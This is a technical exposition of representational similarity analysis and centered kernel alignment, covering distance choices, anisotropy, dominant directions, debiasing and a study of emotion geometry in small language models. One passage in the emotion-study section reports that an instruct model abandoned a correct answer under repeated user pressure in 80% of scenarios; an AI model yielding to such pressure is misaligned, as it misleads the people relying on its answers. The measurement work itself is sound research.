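RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions with computer models. The review *Representational geometry* (2013) points out that comparing distances avoids having to match neurons to model units, which usually takes a separate set of experimental data. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the table of distances as a summary of which distinctions a representation emphasises.

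There are three steps:

1. Choose $N$ inputs. Often each "input" is an average, such as the mean vector for several passages about fear.
2. For each model, compute the distance between every pair of inputs. This gives an $N\times N$ table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). It is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so the $N(N-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal hold all the information.
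3. List those entries in the same order for both models and correlate the two lists. Pearson correlation uses the distances themselves, and Spearman correlation uses only their ranks.

For example, 21 inputs give 210 pairwise distances. Each input is involved in 20 of them, so the distances are not independent, and a significance test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

### Euclidean, cosine and correlation distance

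The second step requires choosing a distance measure. A common offset affects cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) but not Euclidean distance.

Correlation distance is one minus the Pearson correlation between the coordinates of two vectors, which equals their cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean from its coordinates. Subtracting the mean removes an offset that shifts every coordinate equally, but offsets in language models are often concentrated in a few coordinates. If the whole offset lies in one of 768 coordinates, the subtraction removes only 1/768 of its squared length, so correlation distance behaves almost exactly like cosine distance.

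The effect of a large offset on cosine distance can be worked out exactly enough to be useful. Let $e$ be the unit vector along the offset and $a$ the offset's length. Each representation can be written as

$$x_i=(a+p_i)\,e+q_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the input's deviation along the offset and $q_i$ is its deviation at right angles to it. If $a$ is much larger than the deviations, scaling $x_i$ to length one gives approximately $e+q_i/a$. For two unit vectors, cosine distance is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance, so

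$$1-\cos(x_i,x_j)\;\approx\;\frac{\|q_i-q_j\|^2}{2a^2}.$$

The four inputs (12, 2), (8, −2), (11, −1) and (9, 1), which have an offset of length 10, already come fairly close to this limit:

| Pair | Squared Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Large-offset formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 2) and (8, −2) | 32 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| (8, −2) and (9, 1) | 10 | 0.063 | 0.045 |
| (12, 2) and (11, −1) | 10 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
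| (11, −1) and (9, 1) | 8 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| (8, −2) and (11, −1) | 10 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| (12, 2) and (9, 1) | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.005 |

Four of the pairs have the same Euclidean distance, but their cosine distances differ by a factor of up to 42. The last pair differs mostly along the offset, and differences in that direction barely affect cosine distance.

The factor $1/(2a^2)$ is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the ranks or a Pearson correlation. A large offset alone therefore does not scramble a cosine RDM, even if every raw cosine is above 0.99. The RDM ranks pairs by their Euclidean distance, leaving out the direction of the offset.

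This ranking differs from the one centred cosines would give. Centred cosines compare only the directions of the deviations, while the formula also depends on their lengths. If one model has a large offset and another has almost none, their raw cosine RDMs measure somewhat different things, and the correlation between them may be low for that reason alone.

### Unequal variances and numerical precision

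A high-variance direction can dominate the squared distance $\|q_i-q_j\|^2$ as well as cosine similarity, so neither Euclidean nor cosine distance is always safer. If the direction of greatest variance coincides with the offset, cosine distance largely removes that variance, while Euclidean distance keeps all of it. If the two directions are at right angles, both distances keep it. Timkey and van Schijndel found that three coordinates almost completely determined the Euclidean distances in one layer of GPT-2, which shows that Euclidean distance can be unreliable even though it leaves out the offset.

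Low numerical precision can also cause problems. Many researchers run models in half precision (float16), a 16-bit format that keeps about three significant digits. Just below 1, neighbouring float16 values are about 0.0005 apart. If unrelated inputs have an average cosine of 0.997, only about six steps separate that average from 1, so an RDM stored in float16 would consist largely of ties. Single precision (float32) has about 50,000 steps in the same interval.

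### Emotion concepts in twelve small models

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) used RSA to test whether different models arrange emotions in the same way. The study covered six families of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It used a base model and an instruct model from each family. An instruct model is the base model further trained to follow instructions.

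Jeong gave the models short passages describing 21 emotional states, including fear, pride and a neutral state. He took the activation vector at the last token of each passage, averaged the vectors for each emotion, and subtracted the mean of the 21 averages from each. He then used the cosines between these centred vectors to build one RDM per model, and compared the RDMs using Spearman correlation.

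The instruct models from five of the families correlated strongly with one another. Their ten pairwise correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and averaged 0.83. The two Llama models had the highest correlation, although one has 2.7 times as many parameters as the other. Within each of these families, the base and instruct models correlated at 0.92 or more.

Gemma-3 1B, a small Google model, was the exception. Its instruct version correlated with the other five instruct models at 0.53 to 0.63, but its base version correlated with all eleven other models, including its instruct version, at only 0.17 to 0.25.

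The agreement among the other five could have several causes. All the models processed the same passages, so two passages could be similar in every model because they share words. Training data also overlap between model families. Jeong leaves open whether the shared arrangement comes from the training objective, the data or the language itself.

Even when two models really do share an arrangement, we can infer little about their behaviour from it. Jeong compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. When a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer for five turns, the instruct version of Qwen gave up its correct answer in 80% of scenarios, while Llama's did so in 20%. Llama also followed formatting rules better, scoring 0.85 to Qwen's 0.61. Yet their emotion RDMs correlated at 0.81, close to the average for the five families, so representational similarity would have been a poor guide to how the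 two models act. This is only one pair of models, and there was no strong reason to expect the arrangement of emotions to determine whether a model gives in to a user.

### Why rescaling an RDM changes nothing

Jeong attributes Gemma's low correlations to anisotropy. The base model's mean random cosine was 0.997, the highest of the twelve. He first tried to correct for this by deriving a baseline from the mean random cosine, subtracting it from every entry of the RDM, and dividing by the entries' standard deviation. The correlations did not change, and he proves that this correction cannot change them.

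Replacing every entry $r$ of an RDM with $(r-b)/s$, where $s>0$ and both constants are the same for the whole table, doesn't change its Spearman or Pearson correlation with another RDM. Spearman correlation depends only on the ranks of the entries, which stay the same. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean, so subtracting $b$ has no effect. Dividing by $s$ also has no effect, because it scales the covariance and the standard deviation equally. The same holds if both models' RDMs are transformed, even with different values of $b$ and $s$.

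The proof also covers Park and colleagues' correction for raw cosines, $(s-\mu)/(1-\mu)$, if it is applied to a single layer's RDM. That correction makes individual scores easier to interpret but has no effect on RSA. Applying an increasing curve, like the ones Tacheny fitted to sentence encoders, also leaves Spearman correlation unchanged, though it can change Pearson correlation. To change the ranks, researchers have to correct the vectors before computing distances, for example by removing dominant directions.

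Rescaling by the distance to 1 can also make other comparisons worse. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), an earlier study by Jeong, the mean random cosine of Gemma-3 1B's instruct version was 0.988. Dividing the effects of steering the model (adding an emotion vector to its activations) by the remaining 0.012 made them more than 80 times larger. The effects were already far larger for Gemma than for the other models, so the correction widened the gap.

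### Is Gemma's result due to anisotropy?

Jeong concludes that raw cosine RDMs are unreliable for models with a mean random cosine above 0.95, and recommends flagging such models. On this reading, Gemma's vectors are so nearly parallel that the differences between them are mostly noise.

The anisotropy figure of 0.997 does not describe the vectors in the RDM, however. Jeong computed it from 20 short neutral sentences without centring. He did centre the emotion vectors, and subtracting the mean of the 21 averages removed their common offset, so the offset behind the 0.997 cannot have dominated the emotion cosines. Even without centring, the offset alone would have preserved the ranks of the distances, according to the large-offset formula.

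The spread of the RDM entries also counts against the idea that the emotion vectors were nearly parallel. Parallel vectors would give almost equal distances, but Gemma's base model had the most varied distances of all twelve models. (The methods section describes its RDM as having a low standard deviation, which contradicts the reported value of 0.333.)

That standard deviation gives an approximate participation ratio for the 21 emotion vectors once they are scaled to length one. Because the vectors are centred, this ratio can be at most about 20.

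| Model | Mean random cosine | Standard deviation of RDM | Participation ratio, approx. | Correlation with the five families' instruct models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five other instruct models | 0.49–0.85 | 0.09–0.13 | 15–17 | 0.74–0.92 |
| Gemma-3 1B instruct | 0.982 | 0.165 | 13 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Gemma-3 1B base | 0.997 | 0.333 | 6 | about 0.2 |

The emotion differences in Gemma's base model are concentrated in far fewer directions than in the others, so uneven variance is a more plausible explanation than the offset. One or two directions unrelated to emotion, perhaps reflecting how a passage ends, could account for most of the differences between the model's vectors. The evidence is thin because it comes from one unusual model family, and we can't tell from a participation ratio what the dominant directions encode.

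Numerical precision might also have contributed. Jeong ran every model in half precision, and Gemma's base model produced invalid values from about layer 12 of 26 onwards. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that activations in Gemma-3 models exceed float16's maximum of about 65,500, and uses float32 for them.

The emotion vectors came from layer 9, before the invalid values appeared. A mean random cosine of 0.997 implies that a typical deviation is about 5.5% as long as the offset. Rounding a vector to float16 changes it by at most 0.05% of its length, or about 1% of that deviation, so rounding the final vectors would not have destroyed the differences between typical sentences. But errors could still have built up over the first nine layers, and the differences between emotion averages may be smaller than those between sentences. Rerunning the model in float32, as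 Jeong suggests, would settle whether rounding errors distorted the emotion vectors.

The invalid values also restricted which layers Jeong could compare. He chose the layer with the lowest average cosine between the 21 centred vectors, but only the first dozen or so layers of Gemma's base model gave usable numbers. The base model's chosen layer was 9, and the instruct model's was 15, which was not available for the base model. Jeong presents this apparent shift as an effect of post-training, but it may come partly from the number format.

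The selection rule favours layers where the vectors have similar lengths, which are not necessarily the layers where the emotions are most distinct. The average cosine between 21 vectors cannot be lower than −1/20, and 21 centred vectors of equal length always have exactly that average, however well the model separates the emotions.

Correlations can also be very low without extreme anisotropy. Mistral 7B's instruct version had the lowest mean random cosine in the study, 0.49, but two RDMs from this model, one based on reading passages and the other on generating stories, correlated at only 0.09. Changing eight details of the story method together, such as the token position and which mean to subtract, lowered the correlation to 0.02. Storing the model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 gave a correlation of 0.22. Jeong's descriptions of one of these conditions conflict, so it is hard to say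 exactly how much each change contributed. Still, several of these correlations within one model are as low as those between Gemma's base model and the others.

### Easy features take up more variance

High variance can come from incidental details like punctuation or number formats, but it can also come from a feature that the model uses and that is no more important than features with less variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) demonstrated this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training small networks to report two features of a list of binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

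The networks learned to report both features perfectly on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The first two principal components separated inputs only by the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature and fell to chance on the hard one.

Learning order explained part of the difference, since training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features that were common in the training data also took up more variance than rare ones of equal difficulty. Some image networks were exceptions to the bias and represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

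A small example shows how much a dominant direction can affect RSA. Suppose a network represents an easy yes/no feature as 3 or −3 in one direction and an unrelated hard feature as 1 or −1 in another. The easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance. A difference in the easy feature adds 36 to the squared distance between two inputs, while a difference in the hard feature adds only 4. If a second network has the same easy feature but an unrelated hard one, the squared distances in the two networks correlate at 0.99. If it instead shares only the hard feature, the correlation is 0.01. Cosine distances give the same correlations because all the vectors have the same length.

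Lampinen and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. Two networks that computed the same pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. They used Euclidean distance, but cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results. RSA can therefore both overstate and understate how much two networks have in common.

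A single strong feature may also explain agreement between models and people. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models is implicitly driven by a Concreteness Effect* (2025) compared cosine RDMs from word embeddings and language models with people's choices of the odd one out among three words. It attributes the agreement largely to concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive. A high correlation in such a study therefore does not show that models and people agree on finer distinctions.

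Similarity and function can also be mismatched for reasons other than unequal variances. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) analyses four artificial neurons that respond to positions on a circle. Rotating all the neurons' preferred positions by 45 degrees raised the similarity between two inputs from 0 to 0.5 when the inputs were a quarter-circle apart. A linear readout could recover the position perfectly both before and after the rotation. Removing a dominant direction would not fix this mismatch, because the rotation changes the similarities without changing what the neurons encode.

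### Whitened unbiased RDM comparison

Neuroscientists have developed a more refined version of RSA, but it addresses a different problem, the effect of measurement noise on distances. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that noise inflates distances. Even if two stimuli produce exactly the same brain activity, their noisy measurements will differ. The inflation can vary between pairs of stimuli and lead RSA to favour the wrong model. In one simulation of pure noise, ordinary RSA chose the same one of two candidate models about 77% of the time.

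To remove this bias, they measure the difference between two stimuli in separate sessions and multiply the results from different sessions, so that independent noise averages out. They also allow for the fact that distances sharing a stimulus have correlated errors. If $d$ is the list of measured distances, $m$ the list a model predicts, and $V$ the covariance of the errors in the distances, their score is

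$$\frac{d^\top V^{-1}m}{\sqrt{(d^\top V^{-1}d)\,(m^\top V^{-1}m)}}.$$

The "whitening" here applies to errors in the distances, not to directions in activation space, so a dominant direction affects each distance as much as before. Measurement noise is a smaller concern for language models because they usually return the same vector for the same input, although averages over a few passages still contain sampling error. If researchers use ordinary distances and assume equal, independent noise, the squared-Euclidean version of this score equals linear CKA.

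### The choice of inputs can matter more

Researchers may spend much effort choosing a similarity measure when the set of inputs has a larger effect. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested this with vowels, whose physical arrangement is known independently of any neural network. Two resonance frequencies of the vocal tract place each vowel on a plane, and the distances between vowels on that plane give a reference RDM. They scored 27 representations of speech in fifteen languages against this RDM.

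They focused on the gap between trained speech models and simple, unlearned summaries of the sound spectrum. For one such pair in English, the gap in correlation with the reference was 0.0545. They then drew random sets of five vowels from the 28 English categories. Two researchers who each used a different set would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the 0.0545 gap.

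The number of vowels hardly changed the average gap, but the gap's standard deviation across draws fell from 0.144 with five vowels to 0.023 with twenty. Rankings of the 27 representations also became more consistent, with the correlation between two random draws rising from 0.54 with five vowels to 0.93 with fourteen.

Grouping the inputs differently could also favour some models. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average, while the six strongest gained only 0.03.

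Changing the distance measure had a smaller estimated effect on the gap than changing the vowels, and the confidence interval for the effect of distance included zero. But that estimate came from changing the distance on the acoustic reference, which has only two coordinates, so it does not show how much dominant directions in the networks' own activations would matter. In a separate test of whether RSA or CKA responded more to the number of vowels, switching between cosine and Euclidean distance changed the answer in four of five cases.

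The emotion study depends on its inputs in the same way. Its 21 emotions are enough to avoid the instability of a five-item set, but several, such as afraid, anxious and nervous, are close in meaning. Repeating the analysis on random subsets would show how much the correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 depend on which emotions were included.

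## Why centered kernel alignment mostly reads the largest directions

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works much like RSA, but it compares tables of inner products between inputs instead of tables of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), and it has become one of the most common measures for this purpose. CKA subtracts the mean first, which removes the effect of a common offset, but uneven variance can still affect it, and more strongly than it affects several rival measures.

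### The formula

Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' representations of the same $n$ inputs, with one row per input and the mean already subtracted. The models may have different numbers of neurons. $XX^\top$ is then the first model's $n\times n$ table of inner products between inputs, and $YY^\top$ is the second model's. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with the entries of each written out as one long list:

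$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if no neuron in one model correlates with any neuron in the other. Rotating either cloud of points or multiplying it by a number leaves the score unchanged.

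Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite the formula in terms of principal components. Each component gives every input a value, which is the input's position along that direction. Let $u_i$ be the list of these values for the first model's $i$-th component, scaled to length one, and let $\lambda_i$ be the component's eigenvalue. Let $w_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for the second model. Then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

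Because the data are centred, $u_i\cdot w_j$ is the correlation between the two components across inputs. Each pair of components contributes its squared correlation multiplied by both eigenvalues. A shared direction with ten times the variance of another shared direction in both models counts a hundred times as much.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, uses the same squared correlations but doesn't weight them by the eigenvalues, so a component with almost no variance counts as much as the largest. Whitening both models' representations before computing CKA also removes the weights, but then every pair of models looks identical once there are as many neurons as inputs.

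### A worked example

Suppose each of two models has one direction with eigenvalue 10 and fifty with eigenvalue 1, so the squared eigenvalues in each add up to 100 + 50 = 150. If the models share only the large direction and everything else is uncorrelated, CKA is 100/150, or 0.67. If they share the fifty small directions and differ on the large one, CKA is 50/150, or 0.33. The large direction contributes twice as much to CKA as the fifty small ones combined, although it holds only 17% of the variance.

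With a top eigenvalue of 100, the score becomes 0.995 (nearly identical) for models that agree only on the top direction and 0.005 (essentially unrelated) for models that agree only on the other fifty.

A low score can also come from scale alone. If two models share all fifty-one directions perfectly, but the first has a top eigenvalue of 100 while the second has equal variance everywhere, their CKA is 0.21. In general, when two models share the same $d$ components and only one has equal variance in all of them, CKA is $\sqrt{\text{PR}/d}$, where PR is the other model's participation ratio.

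*Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that one or two components can hold 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of language models with massive activations. If one direction holds half the variance and five hundred others split the rest equally, the large one accounts for 99.8% of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found this kind of dominance in Llama 2 chat models by comparing each layer with its neighbours. In the 7-billion-parameter model, average CKA dropped sharply at layers 4 and 12 and stayed high elsewhere. The correlation between neighbouring layers' top three components followed the same pattern, but the correlation between their top ten did not.

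High CKA scores also exaggerate how close two sets of representations are. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives that when a small change is added to a model's activations, CKA stays at 1 to first order, and the leading drop depends on the square of the change. When one direction dominates, changing the activations by 10% of their size lowers the score by something like 0.01. So a CKA of 0.99 between a model's activations with and without some instruction does not mean the instruction had almost no effect.

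### Deleting components from BERT

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed two tests for a similarity measure. The measure should respond when a representation loses important information, and it should respond little to a change of random seed, since networks that differ only in their seed behave much alike.

The first test used vectors from the last layer of BERT base, which has 768 neurons. The researchers deleted principal components one by one, starting with the smallest, and at each step trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. They also measured the distance between BERT models pre-trained with different seeds, and counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the representation by more than that distance.

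| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (from 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Chance is 50%, so by the time CKA registered the damage, more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing was gone. Only about 23 components were left. Ding and colleagues' own summary is that CKA fails to detect changes in all but the top ten components. (Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Projection-weighted CCA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation.)

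The eigenvalue formula predicts this. Keeping only the top $k$ components of a representation gives it a CKA with the original of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}.$$

In the worked example with a top eigenvalue of 100, deleting all fifty small directions still leaves a CKA of 0.998.

CCA failed the second test. Projection-weighted CCA placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of a BERT with a different random seed than from any other layer of the first model. Changing the seed therefore affected the measured distance more than even a large change in depth. CKA distinguished layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first.

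Ding and colleagues then built a larger benchmark that ranks measures by how well they track differences in what networks can do. Orthogonal Procrustes did consistently well, but on one set of models, no measure predicted performance on unfamiliar data better than chance. The deletion test is also limited, because a probe can use information that BERT does not use. Lower probe accuracy therefore does not prove that BERT used the deleted components.

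### Moving a few points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some inputs move and the rest stay in place. They took a centred representation $X$, made a copy, and shifted part of the copy by a distance $c$ in one direction. If $S$ is the set of points that stay and $\rho$ their share of the total, the CKA between original and copy approaches

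$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of }S\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{PR}}$$

as $c$ grows. The same limit applies if $S$ moves and the rest stays, because CKA depends only on the positions of the points relative to one another.

In the extreme case, moving a single point can bring CKA between the original and changed representations close to zero. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25 and a point of typical length, CKA approaches 5/9,999, or 0.0005, as the point moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 points stay where they were. The point has to move a long way to have a large effect. If it moves in a direction where the others hardly vary, CKA falls to about 0.7 at 45 times the typical length and to 0.2 at 100 times.

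Massive activations on first tokens can be outliers of this size when the matrix has one row per token. CKA will be low if only one of the two models has them, even if the representations otherwise match. If both models have them, CKA will be close to 1 however much the representations otherwise differ, because the strongest pattern in both matrices is whether a token comes first. Davari and colleagues describe a similar case from earlier work, in which large blocks of layers in wide or deep networks had very high CKA with one another because of a few dominant data points.

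A shift can also leave a model's behaviour unchanged. If the weights of the next layer are at right angles to the direction of the shift, that layer gives the same output. Similarly, if a flat boundary separates two classes in a representation, moving one class further away in a suitable direction lowers CKA, but the same classifier still works with the same margin. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have higher or lower CKA scores without much change in their behaviour.

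Some researchers now remove the largest coordinates before computing CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which studies how changes to a language model's input spread through its layers, drops the five highest-variance coordinates from both matrices and cites this group's work as the reason.

### Optimising random data for a high score

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, asked what a high similarity score guarantees. They took recordings of neurons from five experiments on monkeys and, for each experiment, adjusted random noise step by step to make it more similar to the recordings according to one measure. As they did so, they tracked which of the recordings' principal components the adjusted noise captured and whether a classifier could recover the details of the monkeys' task from it.

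Under all the measures, the noise picked up the largest component first. Smaller components followed early under angular Procrustes, a variant of the Procrustes distance, but under CKA they appeared only when the score was already very high. In one experiment, monkeys had to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when the data had a CKA close to 1, it was harder to tell from them than from the recordings which feature the monkeys had to judge.

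The eigenvalues explain the difference. If noise of equal variance replaces one component of a representation, CKA falls by that component's share of the squared eigenvalues. Normalized Bures similarity (NBS), which is the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, falls by its share of the plain eigenvalues, which is its share of the variance. For the two models in the worked example, the measures compare as follows:

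| Top eigenvalue | Directions the models share | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | the large one | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 10 | the fifty small ones | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 100 | the large one | 0.995 | 0.67 |
| 100 | the fifty small ones | 0.005 | 0.33 |

When one direction holds most of the variance, NBS also gives it most of the weight, but does not exaggerate its share. Cloos and colleagues also optimised CKA and the angular Procrustes score together. On the dataset they show, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

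They found no general threshold for a good score. In one dataset, the score at which the task information became nearly as readable as in the recordings ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

Nobody trains language models to maximise CKA with a brain recording, so these experiments show what a high score allows, not what is typical. Two networks trained on similar data could have a high CKA and also agree on the small components. But when Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random data that had the same eigenvalues, the components appeared at almost the same CKA scores. The effect therefore depends on how uneven the variances are, so it should carry over to other data with a similar spectrum.

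### Does any measure win everywhere?

A broader comparison gives less clear support for replacing CKA with Procrustes than these tests do. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested 24 similarity measures on language, image and graph models. Two of their six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether it can separate groups of models trained differently, for example with random labels or a planted shortcut. The last checks whether it gives lower similarity to layers that are further apart in a network.

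No measure ranked first in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Even for language, it did not do well on every test. For BERT models trained on film-review sentiment, CKA's scores correlated strongly with the distance between layers (0.96) but were essentially uncorrelated with differences in accuracy (−0.06). CKA scored 0.38 at separating models by their reliance on shortcuts, where 1 is perfect, while three neighbour-based measures scored 0.64.

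CKA's lead in language may not extend to general-purpose models. The benchmark uses language models fine-tuned on classification tasks and compares their last hidden layers. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff found that fine-tuning can encode the answer to such a task in the coordinate with the highest variance, which would favour a measure that depends mostly on high-variance directions.

Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, reran these tests with a version of CKA that counts only each input's nearest neighbours. This version did best on vision, but ordinary CKA was still clearly the best on language. They also point out a limitation of a common alternative, CKA with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the inner product with a similarity that falls off with distance. If the similarity falls off slowly, the result approaches linear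 CKA and has the same weaknesses.

### Too few inputs

CKA can also be too high for a reason unrelated to dominant directions. With few inputs and many neurons, even two independent sets of random numbers get a high score. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for this chance score, which for two models with $p$ neurons each simplifies to

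$$\frac{p}{p+n+1}.$$

With 4,096 neurons it is 0.80 for 1,000 inputs, 0.29 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 100,000.

The diagonals of the two tables cause the inflation. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input's representation with itself, which is always positive, so the diagonals are similar even when the models' representations are not. With many neurons and few inputs, the diagonals outweigh all the other entries.

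The approximation assumes that all directions have equal variance. For normally distributed data with an uneven spectrum, the same derivation gives the participation ratio in place of $p$. A model with 4,096 neurons and a participation ratio of 4 therefore has a chance score of about 0.004 with 1,000 inputs. Dominant directions reduce this bias but also make the score depend on fewer features. Adding the same amount of random noise in every direction evens out the spectrum and raises the chance score. This fits a finding in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), where adding such noise to representations increased their ordinary CKA.

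The usual remedy is a debiased version of CKA. It sets the diagonals to zero, giving tables $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and replaces the numerator of CKA with

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\,\mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term sums the products of matching entries in the two tables, now only over pairs of different inputs. The other two terms do the centring without the diagonals ($\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones). The denominator uses the same expression, with each table paired with itself. Unrelated representations then score about 0, and scores can be slightly negative.

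Debiasing CKA can overturn a conclusion. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain scans (fMRI) and magnetic recordings (MEG) of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was high throughout. When they shuffled the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to another, the scores barely fell for fMRI and did not fall for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data. For correctly paired data, it was slightly positive for fMRI and showed no alignment for MEG.

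More inputs also help. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, and its debiased score for shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses shuffling to correct any similarity measure, and for CKA the result closely matches the debiased formula. This correction matters for the debate over whether larger models converge, because larger models have more neurons and so higher chance scores.

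Neither debiasing nor shuffling corrects for dominant directions. *Skin-Deep* (2026), a study of how fragile safety training is, compares models by CKA and shuffles the prompts as a control. This control can rule out chance agreement. But if the largest direction in both models tracks prompt length, shuffling also destroys the agreement due to length, so the real score will be far above the shuffled one even though the models share only a sensitivity to length.

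Collecting more data does not correct for biased sampling either. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), random sampling error in CKA shrinks as the sample grows, but under biased sampling the score converges to the value for a differently weighted representation. If most of the prompts are about cooking, adding more like them gives a more precise estimate of how similarly two models represent cooking.

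The number of training examples has a separate effect because it changes the networks themselves. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of networks on separate noisy datasets. The networks agreed least when the training set was at about the size where they could no longer fit it perfectly. The bias described above does not explain this dip, because they measured agreement by neighbour ranks instead of CKA.

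### Centered kernel distance

Even debiased CKA is biased, because it divides one unbiased estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is usually biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They recommend no single measure over the others, but they show that the centered kernel distance (CKD) is easier to estimate. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, and CKD is the straight-line distance between them. The square of CKD has an unbiased estimator.

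They also account for experiments that record only some of a brain's neurons. The error of their estimate shrinks roughly as $1/M+1/N$, where $M$ is the number of inputs and $N$ the number of neurons, so it is most efficient to sample about as many inputs as neurons. The rate does not get worse for more complex inputs such as natural images. Researchers who study language models can usually record every neuron in a layer, so their main constraint is the number of inputs.

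CKD gives dominant directions just as much weight as CKA does. Up to a constant, its square is

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^2+\sum_j\mu_j^2-2\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\mu_j(u_i\cdot w_j)^2 .$$

In the worked example with a top eigenvalue of 100, the squared distance is 100 if the models share only the large direction and 20,000 if they share only the fifty small ones. Unlike CKA, CKD also depends on the overall scale of the activations, so two models with the same geometry but different activation sizes would look far apart.

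### The case for weighting by variance

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately weighted directions by variance. Gradient descent is sensitive to scale, and in simple linear models it learns along the high-variance directions of the input first. Networks trained from different random seeds also develop similar large components. A measure that ignores scale would give the same score to a pair of networks that match only in their large components as to a pair that match only in their small ones. Giving the large directions more weight is reasonable if later layers mostly use them.

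Their main test supports this for image networks. They trained ten convolutional networks with ten layers each, starting from different random weights, and used each measure to find a layer's counterpart in another network. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA and at most 10.6% for plain CCA. The large components were also the ones the networks shared. Near the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, matching the number of image classes.

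CKA had no such advantage in transformers, where all the measures could match layers to some extent and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues leave open whether other weightings would suit some settings better.

For language models, weighting by variance is easier to justify when the model uses its dominant directions. GPT-2 and XLNet hardly rely on theirs in the final layers, while some of the newer models that Macocco and colleagues tested rely on them heavily. But these directions often just favour common words, so a high CKA may largely reflect that two models predict common words in the same places.

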